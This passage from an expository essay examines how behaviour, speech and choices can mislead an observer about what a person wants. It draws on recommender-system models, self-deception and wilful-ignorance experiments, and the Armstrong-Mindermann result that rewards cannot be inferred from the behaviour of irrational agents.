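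In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos, and an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2 control whether she continues. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and she moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q, and once it is done, it gets nothing from further items. Each item before that is worth v on average, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. They call p the "moreishness" of the content, or how strongly it makes people want just one more.

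A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 still wants to be there. This phase lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second, system 2 is done but system 1 keeps her scrolling. This lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

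System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform. If the expected net benefit is negative, she stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
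| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A session of ten items can therefore bring her a benefit of 10 or nothing, and the engineers can't tell which from session length alone. If they keep making the content more moreish, they will see her sessions get longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

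More moreish content can be better for the user, because what appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, and that q stays at 0.8. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the average session grows from 5 items to 6, and the net benefit also grows from 5 to 6. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the average session is nearly 14 items long. A platform that maximizes session length will stop there, well past the user's best point of p = 0.5.

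In the model, system 2 controls the decision to visit, so a visit is evidence that the user expects to benefit. The length of the visit is much weaker evidence, because system 1 may have prolonged it.

These conclusions depend on treating system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences, which Kleinberg and colleagues do explicitly. An observer who took the same approach to Emily would count her resolve to finish the PhD as what she wants and her restlessness as interference. The model is also quite different from Davidson's akrasia, because a user who moves on to the next video without considering whether to stop, like someone who empties a bowl of chips without noticing, has hardly acted against her judgement intentionally.

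### How far ahead a user must plan to steer an algorithm

Users can respond to a recommender system by ignoring what they don't want more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks when this is worth the effort. In his model, a user's deliberative system 2 decides whether to start on a recommended item, and their impulsive system 1 determines how long they stay with it. The algorithm is designed to maximise the total time the user spends, and it infers the user's type from their decisions.

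One of his examples is a woman who listens to music while she works. Calm music benefits her most, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening longer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer 8, and she listens to the singer for twice as long. Suppose too that enough other users are happy to hear the singer that the algorithm recommends the singer by default.

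If she accepts, she gets 8 now and 8 every time after that. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but reveals that she isn't one of the users who like the singer best, and gets 10 every time after that. Let γ be the weight that she gives to each round relative to the one before. Accepting is worth 8/(1 − γ) in total and refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so refusing is better only if γ is more than 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than 5 rounds. If r(calm) and r(singer) are the two rewards, the general condition is

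horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

She would have to plan more than 10 rounds ahead if the singer were worth 9 to her, but only 2 if the singer were worth 5. Users therefore need the most foresight when the tempting content is nearly as good as what they really want. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead will accept the singer every time, and the algorithm will keep recommending the singer. When enough users share her taste, the algorithm recommends calm music anyway, so she doesn't need to plan ahead.

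A small button for showing disinterest can shorten the horizon, even if clicking it is a nuisance. Without the button, she can show her taste only by giving up the singer's music. With it, she can click and still listen to the singer just under half the time the singer comes up. If she listened more often than that, the singer would bring the algorithm at least as much listening time as calm music, and it would have no reason to switch. Suppose clicking costs her 1. In the first round she now gets about half of 8, minus 1, which is 3 instead of nothing. The required horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. In general, if L is the time she spends on calm music divided by the time she spends on the singer, and c is the cost of a click, the condition becomes

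horizon > (r(calm) − L × r(singer) + c) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

This holds only when the burden of clicking is small enough. A burden of 4 would cancel everything she gains by listening to the singer, and the button would be no better than refusing.

Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each kind of content is for them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. The first assumption is doubtful, since people can be wrong about what they want, as the next section discusses. A woman who wrongly believed that the singer helped her concentrate would steer the algorithm away from the music that suited her.

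### Evidence from commitment devices

Someone who expects to give in to temptation can restrict her own choices in advance. The smoker might ask her friend to hold her cigarettes, and Beth's detour serves the same purpose. Economists call such arrangements commitment devices. They are informative because someone content with her future choices would have no obvious reason to restrict them.

The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song reported an experiment of this kind in 2022. As Brown describes it, they let participants set hard-to-override limits on their own smartphone use, without any incentive to do so. 78% set limits that constrained their use and were still using them in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The economists concluded that people use digital media more than they would have chosen to in advance.

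This is better evidence of a self-control problem than session lengths could be, because it includes a choice that people made away from the temptation. But it can't show how many people have such a problem. A donut tempts Alice and Beth equally, but only Beth would set a limit, because Alice wouldn't see the need for one. So the 22% who didn't set a lasting limit could include both people who were happy with their phone use and people who didn't foresee that they would overuse their phones.

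Setting a limit can also be a mistake. Someone might cap her use of a messaging app at twenty minutes a day and then find she can't reply to her family in the evening. Because the limits were hard to override, part of the 22 minutes may have been time people would have been glad to spend. Most participants kept their limits for weeks, which makes this less likely, since they had time to notice a bad choice and correct it.

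Social pressure is harder to rule out. People in a study of phone use may set limits because they think the researchers expect it or because they feel they ought to disapprove of screen time, and neither reason disappears after a few weeks. Researchers could check for this by also offering participants the opposite commitment, a minimum amount of time on the same apps. If many of them accepted both, their limits would look more like compliance or confusion than a considered wish to cut down. Researchers could also charge for the limits, since few people would pay much just to look virtuous to a researcher.

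Even a limit that someone pays for is evidence only of what she wanted when she set it. Before she quit, Emily might gladly have paid for a commitment to stay in her chemistry programme.

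## Self-deception: when both actions and words mislead

If a smoker's behavior doesn't show what she wants, her friend can usually ask her. An akratic smoker will say that she wants to quit but keeps giving in. But a smoker who only likes to think of herself as about to quit may sincerely say the same thing. This second smoker is deceiving herself, which means she holds a false belief because she is motivated to hold it.

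Self-deception is the hardest of the three failures to correct for, because the motive that distorts her view of herself also distorts her answer. Suppose her friend starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she wants to quit. If 90% of smokers who want to quit would say so, and only 5% of those who don't would say the same, her saying so raises the probability to about 95%. But if 80% of those who don't want to quit would also say they do, because they like to believe it, the probability rises only to about 53%. Asking her again won't help, since the same motive will produce the same answer.

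Her actions may mislead him too. She might buy nicotine gum and never open it, because buying it makes her feel like someone who is quitting.

### Deceiving oneself on purpose

On one account, self-deception works like deceiving somebody else. The deceiver knows the truth and intentionally causes the victim to believe something false. *Real Self-Deception* (Mele 1998) explains that this leads to two paradoxes when the deceiver and the victim are the same person. Someone who deceives herself about wanting to quit would apparently have to believe both that she wants to quit and that she doesn't. She would also have to carry out a plan to fool herself while knowing what she was doing, which ought to ruin the plan.

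The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to show that people can hold two contradictory beliefs if they are unaware of one and have a motive for being unaware of it. They played people recordings of voices. Some participants said that their own voice was somebody else's, yet their skin responded as it usually does when people recognise their own voice. Mele objects that a body can react to a familiar sound without the person believing anything about it. Other researchers found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances.

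More recent physiological evidence is just as hard to interpret. In *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026), participants who had received uncertain feedback about their performance showed some bodily signs of lying. The paper suggests that either they were telling a "partial lie" or they had deceived themselves before deceiving anyone else.

### Motivated bias without a plan

Mele thinks the paradoxes arise from the wrong model. To deceive someone can simply mean to cause them to believe something false. He once told his son that some keys were on his desk, wrongly thinking that they were, and so deceived him in this sense without intending to. People can deceive themselves unintentionally too. According to Mele, someone deceives herself in acquiring a belief if

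- the belief is false,
- what she wants biases her treatment of the evidence,
- this bias causes the belief in the normal way, and
- the evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

He doesn't think the last condition is always necessary, because a person can also avoid collecting the unwelcome evidence in the first place.

In one of his examples, Sid wants his classmate Roz to love him. When she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get. He never believed that she didn't love him, so he had no true belief to hide from himself. The smoker could make the same mistake by treating the one work break in twenty when she doesn't smoke as a sign of resolve and the other nineteen as bad days.

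Mele also describes an experiment that the psychologist Ziva Kunda published in 1987. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than both the men and the women who consumed little. Among the men, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When the article described a milder danger, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The women who consumed a lot may have read the threatening article more critically, or less carefully, but they didn't need a plan to mislead themselves in either case.

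The two accounts suggest different ways of finding out what someone wants. If a self-deceiver has a hidden true belief, a clever enough method might reveal it. If Mele is right, the smoker may have no such belief, and her friend can't learn the truth by questioning her, however skilfully he does it. He would have to draw his own conclusion from the evidence she misread.

### Lies, ignorance and sour grapes

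A smoker who talks of quitting only to placate her family is lying, because she knows she doesn't want to quit. She might tell a stranger the truth, whereas a self-deceiver would give the stranger the same answer as everyone else. If a smoker thinks she could easily stop because she has never tried and nobody has told her how hard it is, she is merely ignorant. Good information should change her mind, unless she has some reason to want to believe that quitting is easy.

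Adaptive preferences are hard to tell apart from self-deception. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If the fox falsely believes that the grapes would taste bad, he is deceiving himself. If he instead loses his taste for grapes, his preference has adapted to what he can get, and he holds no false belief.

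A smoker who has failed to quit ten times and now says she is happy to smoke may have adapted her preference, or she may be deceiving herself. If her preference has adapted, her words and actions both express it accurately, and the remaining question is whether anyone should rely on a preference formed this way. If a new drug made quitting easy and she took it at once, a friend could infer that her contentment had depended on thinking she couldn't quit. He still wouldn't know whether her wish to quit had gone away or she had only persuaded herself that it had.

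### Holding an arm in cold water

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people will act to get good news about themselves when the act can't make the news true. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer tolerate it, exercise, and then repeat the cold-water trial. Before the second trial, they told some of the students that longer tolerance after exercise went with a healthy heart and a long life, and told the others that shorter tolerance did. Tolerance shifted in the direction the students had been told was a good sign, although changing how long they kept an arm in the water couldn't improve their hearts.

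Most of the students denied trying to change their times. An observer who took the times at face value would have misjudged how much cold the students could stand, and asking them would not have corrected the mistake.

Quattrone and Tversky adopted Gur and Sackheim's definition and concluded that many of the students believed both that they had tried and that they hadn't. Mele thinks they need only have believed that they hadn't. The students wanted a good result and thought a change in tolerance would be one, which could motivate them to hold on longer, or give up sooner, without recognising what they were doing. He compares them to a woman who goes to law school to win her parents' love but believes she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. Her desire for their love can affect her decision without her believing, even unconsciously, that it does.

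The students' denials alone can't show that they were sincere, since someone who knew she had tried might not want to admit it. But later experiments suggest that uncertainty about the causes of one's own behaviour contributes to self-deception. In *Effort denial in self-deception* (2014), women changed their pain tolerance when it supposedly indicated their future skin quality, but their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction. The paper proposes that people are unsure how much of an action they chose and how much was beyond their control, and adjust the proportions to suit themselves. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) reports four experiments in which people tracked dots, and found self-deception only when the feedback was vague. A smoker's reasons for each cigarette are seldom precise either, so she can easily blame the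 nineteen lapses on stress and credit herself with the one success.

### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied people who could avoid learning whether they were hurting someone. One player chose between two options that paid both players. The chooser always saw their own payoffs, but the other player's payoffs depended on which of two equally likely versions of the game they were playing.

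| Option | Chooser gets | Other player gets, if interests conflict | Other player gets, if interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When the experimenters told choosers that interests conflicted, only 26% took A. The rest gave up a dollar so that the other player would get four more. Choosers in a second group could click a button, for free, to find out which version they were playing, and 44% didn't. If the people willing to give up the dollar had simply wanted a fair outcome, they would all have clicked, and at most about 26% of the second group would have stayed ignorant.

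Other researchers have repeated this result many times. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment in which 22% chose selfishly when informed and 53% stayed ignorant. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants in total. When people could avoid the information, 40% did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people were given it.

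In the 14 studies of the original game collected in Grossman and Hua's *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025), the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%, and was 45% overall. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when people had to actively choose whether to look, and fell further when they were shown the information unless they declined it. So some people may not click because they aren't paying attention or because not clicking is the default. A few seem to avoid the information to stay generous, because knowing the payoffs might tempt them to be selfish.

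### How avoiding information can protect a self-image

A person who wants a fair outcome should click for the information. Leaving inattention aside, someone who doesn't click may be selfish and have no use for it. Or she may want to seem fair to herself and prefer not to know, because the information could force her to choose between a dollar and her good opinion of herself.

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, and later Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, developed self-signalling models to describe this last motive. In these models, one part of a person makes the decisions and knows how much she cares about others. Another part doesn't know this and has to judge her by what she does. We can also think of the second part as her future self, who will remember what she did but not why.

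Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, adapted Bénabou and Tirole's model to choices like the one in this game. When interests conflict, a person who gives up her dollar gets

θW − c + μE[θ]

Here W is what the other player gains, c is what it costs her, and θ is the weight she places on other people's money. E[θ] is her self-image, the average θ among people who would act as she did knowing what she knew, and μ measures how much she cares about her self-image. If she keeps the dollar, she gets only the last term, where E[θ] is the self-image that comes from keeping it.

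In a made-up group of ten people, W = 4 and c = 1. Two are selfish, with θ = 0, and don't care about their self-image. Four are lukewarm, with θ = 0.2, and four are generous, with θ = 0.3. For these eight, μ = 1.

Suppose first that everyone knows interests conflict. A lukewarm person values the other player's gain at 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the dollar she would give up. But if only the selfish keep the dollar, keeping it gives her a self-image of 0. Giving it up puts her among eight people whose average θ is 0.25, so she gets 0.8 − 1 + 0.25 = 0.05 and gives it up. The generous people do too, so only two people in ten act selfishly.

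Now suppose the button is available, the lukewarm people take A without looking, and everyone else looks, the selfish ones out of curiosity. A lukewarm person who stays ignorant has a self-image of 0.2. If she looked, one of two things would happen:

- If interests align, she would take A along with the generous and the selfish, whose average θ is 0.2.
- If they conflict, she would give up her dollar, as the generous do, and get 0.8 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.1.

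Looking is therefore worth 0.15 to her on average and staying ignorant is worth 0.2, so she doesn't look. Four people in ten stay ignorant, although only two in ten act selfishly when they know the consequences. Dana, Weber and Kuang found a similar pattern, with 44% staying ignorant and 26% acting selfishly when they knew the consequences.

The three motives lead to different predictions:

| What she wants | If she knows interests conflict | If she can look before choosing | If she can look only after choosing | If ignorance costs money |
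|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Takes A | Doesn't care | Doesn't care | Won't pay |
| A fair outcome | Takes B | Looks | Doesn't care | Won't pay |
| To seem fair to herself | Often takes B | Often avoids looking | Has no reason to avoid looking | May pay |

Grossman and van der Weele tested the last two columns. In one experiment, some people had to say what they would choose in each version of the game, so that ignorance could no longer excuse them. Only 26% of them stayed ignorant, compared with 54% of people who could look before choosing. If people wanted fair outcomes, we would expect the opposite, because information helps them choose fairly only if they get it before choosing. In the other experiment, 12% of participants paid half a euro not to know, which neither a selfish person nor a fair one has any reason to do. That group had only 33 people, so the true share could be anywhere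 from 4% to 28%, and some may have paid by mistake.

The choosers probably weren't trying to impress other people, because they were anonymous and the other player never learned whether they had looked. But each person took part in only one version of the experiment, so the results show that concern for self-image affects some people's choices without identifying those people. An observer who sees one person decline to click still can't tell which row of the table she belongs in.

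Avoiding information isn't always self-deception, either. The lukewarm people in the example can truthfully tell themselves that they would have been fair if they had known. Their self-image is also accurate, because the part of the self that judges them takes into account that they chose not to look. For self-deception, that part has to be more gullible. Bodner and Prelec allowed for a person who takes her own actions at face value and overlooks her motive for them. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) built on this approach to model self-deception. The cold-water experiment seems to require this gullibility, because a student who fully allowed for her effort to hold on longer would learn nothing good about her heart from having done so.

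### Mistakes about oneself that need no motive

People can also be wrong about what they want even when they have no wish to be wrong. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work when they would want an AI system to draft a reply. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-5 generate 16 scenarios that varied in the email's urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. For each of 15 pairs of scenarios, participants chose the one where they would welcome help more. They later ranked the four factors by importance.

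On average, participants ranked urgency first (2.06), narrowly ahead of effort (2.18). But their choices depended mainly on effort, which had a correlation of about 0.6 with how strongly they wanted help, compared with about zero for urgency. Lai and colleagues then predicted the choices by giving each factor a weight. Weights based on the participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, slightly worse than equal weights, at 58.9%. Weights based on the choices themselves reached 61.3%, though they were fitted to the same choices they predicted. With only 16 scenarios, urgency could still matter for some people or some kinds of email.

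Participants mentioned urgency in about 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections afterwards. A simple explanation is that urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember. This would be an ordinary error of introspection, and a designer could reduce it by asking people for their reasons as they choose. Lai and colleagues suggest that a motive may also have contributed, since "I need to meet a deadline" sounds more professional than "I want to avoid the effort". A researcher could test this by asking participants to watch a stranger's choices and rank what mattered to the stranger. If they overrated urgency just as much, a wish to look professional would probably not be the reason.

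The smoker's friend could try something similar by describing to the smoker someone who smokes at nineteen breaks out of twenty and owns an unopened packet of nicotine gum, then asking her whether that person wants to quit. If she says no but maintains that she herself does, she may know something relevant that he left out. If she can't say what it is, self-deception becomes more likely.

### Evidence that the motive doesn't distort

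An observer can look for choices that don't affect what the person thinks of herself. Grossman and van der Weele did this when they let people look at the payoffs after choosing. The smoker's friend could offer her either a month of nicotine patches or a month at a gym, so she can feel virtuous whichever she picks. If she keeps choosing the gym, he has some reason to doubt that she wants to quit, although she may just like exercise. Asking whether she wants to be free of her craving, a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense, is less useful here because she would like to believe that she does.

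Other people's reports can help because other people don't share the smoker's motive for deceiving herself. Her sister may have noticed that she turns down every invitation that would mean an evening without cigarettes. But the sister may have her own motives, and may have believed what the smoker told her. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own falsehoods show fewer signs of lying and so deceive others better. If he was right, other people's reports are most useful when they describe what the smoker did rather than what she said.

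Finally, an observer can show the person the discrepancy and see how she reacts. Someone who has made an ordinary error about urgent emails has little reason to resist correction, but a self-deceiver may accept the facts and explain them away. In *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave two groups the same test, but only one group got answer hints. That group then predicted higher scores than the other group on a second test, which they knew would have no hints, but did no better on it. They seem to have credited their own ability for points they got from the hints.

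*The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance, Gino and colleagues, 2015) found that such overconfidence faded only after repeated evidence of people's real ability, and that people could still deceive themselves again afterwards. Two of the paper's four authors, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, have since faced allegations of data fabrication in other work, which both deny, so this result needs independent confirmation. If it is confirmed, the smoker's friend won't learn much from one frank conversation with her, and should watch how her view of herself changes as the evidence accumulates.

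He should also decide in advance what would change his mind. If he treats her agreement as a confession and her denial as further self-deception, nothing she says can count against his theory, even if she does want to quit.

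## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a mistake from a want

Suppose the smoker's friend knew what she would do in every possible situation, including how she would answer any question. He still couldn't work out from this alone whether she smokes because she wants to or by mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the same is true of anyone who might be irrational. They also argued that looking for the simplest explanation doesn't help.

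### Planners and reward functions

Their argument starts from the idea that behaviour depends on two things. The person's reward function R describes what she wants. A planner p is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and errors. Her policy π is the complete list of what she does in each situation, so

p(R) = π

The friend can observe at most π and has to infer both p and R from it. This is like trying to work out two numbers from their sum.

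Say she smokes at every work break and never in front of her niece. Here are four explanations:

| What she wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| To smoke at breaks, but not in front of her niece | She always does what she wants most |
| Never to smoke | She does what she wants most, except that she gives in to craving at breaks |
| Nothing | She smokes at breaks and abstains in front of her niece, whatever she wants |
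| To smoke in front of her niece, but not at breaks | She always does what she wants least |

The first smoker is rational, the second makes mistakes, the third has habits but no wants, and the fourth is perfectly anti-rational. All four behave identically, so watching a smoker for longer gives no evidence about which of the four she is.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner like the third smoker's, which ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy, so it produces that policy from any reward function. Complete knowledge of the smoker's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function, and she might want to smoke, to quit or to do something unrelated to smoking.

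A cautious helper can't avoid the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever plan a helper chooses, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best plan by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose the smoker's reward function scores plans from −1 to 1, and the friend's plan scores v. It falls short of the best plan by 1 − v. If her reward function is the exact opposite, the plan scores −v and falls short by 1 + v. One of these shortfalls must be at least 1, which is half the largest possible shortfall of 2.

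### Ambiguities that more evidence can resolve

Some other ambiguities in inferring wants are easier to deal with. For example, the scale of the numbers in a reward function is arbitrary but harmless.

A more serious ambiguity is whether a person values something for itself or for its consequences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists have dealt with this problem. They point out that an observer who assumes noisy rationality can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. If the smoker lights up at 95% of breaks, smoking gets a reward of −0.05 and abstaining gets −3.00. The difference is 2.94, as in the earlier calculation for the same record.

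But this reward function counts everything an action leads to as part of the reward for that action. Suppose she puts on a nicotine patch every morning only because it will help her quit. The logarithm rule implies that she likes wearing patches, and would keep wearing them even if the manufacturer took out the nicotine and told her so. An observer could test this by watching whether she wears the new patches. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that seeing someone act in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards, up to a constant.

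Results like this assume that the observer already knows how she plans. If he doesn't, he can explain her behaviour in the second environment with another error as easily as with another want. Adding environments makes the policy longer, but the theorem applies to policies of any length.

In the 2000s the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences, but only with the help of further assumptions. For example, a gambler might bet on heads whenever a coin has landed tails several times in a row, even at slightly worse odds. If he is betting to win money, he seems to believe, wrongly, that heads is due. But he may simply enjoy backing the side that has been losing, in which case he has made no mistake. Most people would assume that he wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without such assumptions.

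### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

The theorem allows absurd planners, and preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, though it does get around many similar impossibility results. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description.

Take the shortest program that describes any planner and reward function that fit the smoker's behaviour. Running that planner on that reward function gives her policy. A few more instructions then turn the policy into any of three "degenerate" explanations:

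- Every action is worth 0, and she follows the policy regardless.
- Following the policy is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, and she picks the action with the highest value.
- Following the policy is worth −1 and anything else is worth 0, and she picks the action with the lowest value.

These are versions of the third, first and fourth smokers in the table. Each is at most a few instructions longer than the simplest possible explanation.

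Reversing an explanation also adds little to its length. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose the smoker never wants to smoke but gives in at breaks. In the reversed explanation, she always wants to smoke and does what she wants least, except at breaks, when she smokes regardless of what she wants. The two explanations predict the same behaviour, but a friend who believed the reversed one would encourage her to smoke in front of her niece.

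Armstrong and Mindermann proved these two results. They only conjecture, with informal arguments, that a reasonable explanation, one that fits human judgements about her biases, is much longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of what someone pays already includes this effect. A reasonable explanation has to add how much of the price came from the digits and how much from wanting the chocolate, and do the same for every other bias. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one, though this is weak evidence that none exists.

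The conjecture matters a lot because the usual way of favouring simplicity halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program. If the degenerate explanations were 50 bits longer than the reasonable one, they would be about a quadrillion times less probable. They are more probable only if the reasonable explanation is longer than they are. The argument from reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, because it compares the reasonable explanation with its reversed version. If those two differed in length by ten bits, the shorter would be about 1,000 times more probable, but nothing in the proof guarantees that the shorter one is true.

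One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation of the smoker is the single character "0" and every other explanation is very long, but they would have to know the true explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to run a planner, find a maximum or flip a sign. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", but ordinary programming languages meet these conditions.

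Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate explanations nearly as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture that uses the first in some situations and the second in the rest.

### What speech and brain data add

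Asking her would not solve the friend's problem, because her answers are part of her behaviour and the theorem already covers them. A planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants will fit her answers as well as one that makes her tell the truth. To learn anything from what she says, he has to assume something about how her words relate to her wants, for instance that people are usually right about what they want when they are calm. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions, so he would also have to decide which of her answers to trust.

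Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing as if he holds them. Alice stays in the game. She may want to win money and think, given the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think, given his confidence, that he probably will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same move. Looking inside Alice's head would provide evidence about her motive that her behaviour can't.

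If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Even then, we would have to be sure that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. With a human Alice, we would have to work out which patterns in her brain represent winning, Bob and money. Scanning the smoker's brain might show that one process leads her to smoke and another holds her back, but the friend would still have to decide which of them expresses what she wants.

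### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem still applies to people, so these judgements must rely on shared assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because each is about which wants are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

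The smoker's friend probably makes several assumptions without noticing. He assumes that people generally do better at getting what they want than if they acted at random, which rules out the possibility that the smoker is anti-rational. He may also assume that people's choices are more distorted during a craving than on a quiet morning, which makes it more likely that the smoker is giving in to craving than that he wants to smoke at breaks.

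Shared assumptions would explain why people agree, but would not show that they are right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Two of the smoker's friends who grew up in the same town might agree about her because they learned to explain behaviour in the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider their result an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison isn't exact, because what the smoker wants is a fact about her. Her wants could instead be compared to other things we can't observe directly, since the evidence for a scientific theory always fits other theories too. But scientists can usually dismiss silly alternatives as needlessly complicated, and the friend can't dismiss the mirror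 image of the true explanation for that reason.

### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

If an observer knew what someone wanted in some situations, he could study how she goes wrong there and correct for it elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated agents in small mazes, where some squares carried rewards and others penalties. The agents were rational, short-sighted, over- or underconfident, or time-inconsistent, and half also chose with random noise. A neural network used 7,000 mazes with known rewards to learn how each kind of agent planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.

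The researchers also tried a method that used no known rewards. It learned the planner and the rewards together, starting from a planner trained to be rational. They scored each method by how much of the available reward one could collect by relying on its inferences.

| Method | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
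| Learn both together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last method failed completely at inferring rewards but was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of a rational agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from rationality. It had found a planner and a reward function that together predicted behaviour well, but the reward function was almost useless by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem, and testing the method's predictions in new mazes did not reveal it.

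Starting from a rational planner is a normative assumption. It makes the method less likely to settle on the anti-rational explanation, but more likely to conclude that the smoker smokes because she wants to.

Shah and colleagues were disappointed overall. They concluded that their neural network lost more by planning only approximately than it gained by learning the agent's biases. When the agent was fully rational, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, and the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. But their conclusion depends on the exact planner being nearly right about the agent. When the agent was rational but noisy, the same planner recovered only 8.7%.

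Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid this loss by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. It scores close to the maximum on the same kind of mazes. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that was meant to pick up an object and move it to a goal. The network saw only gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. A second robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. With enough examples paired with the true goals, the network can interpret an anti-rational agent, such as an arm that reaches for the mirror image of its goal, as easily as a rational one.

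The method works only on behaviour of the same kind as its training examples, and someone has to supply the rewards for those examples. Researchers can do this for robots because they choose the robots' goals. They can also pay people to win at chess and study their blunders, but blunders at chess may reveal little about cravings. To learn how people go wrong when they try to quit smoking, researchers would need smokers whose real wants they already knew. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives this difficulty as a reason for using simulations, since experimenters who misjudged what their subjects wanted could not discover the error from the data.

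### When a bias makes wants easier to infer

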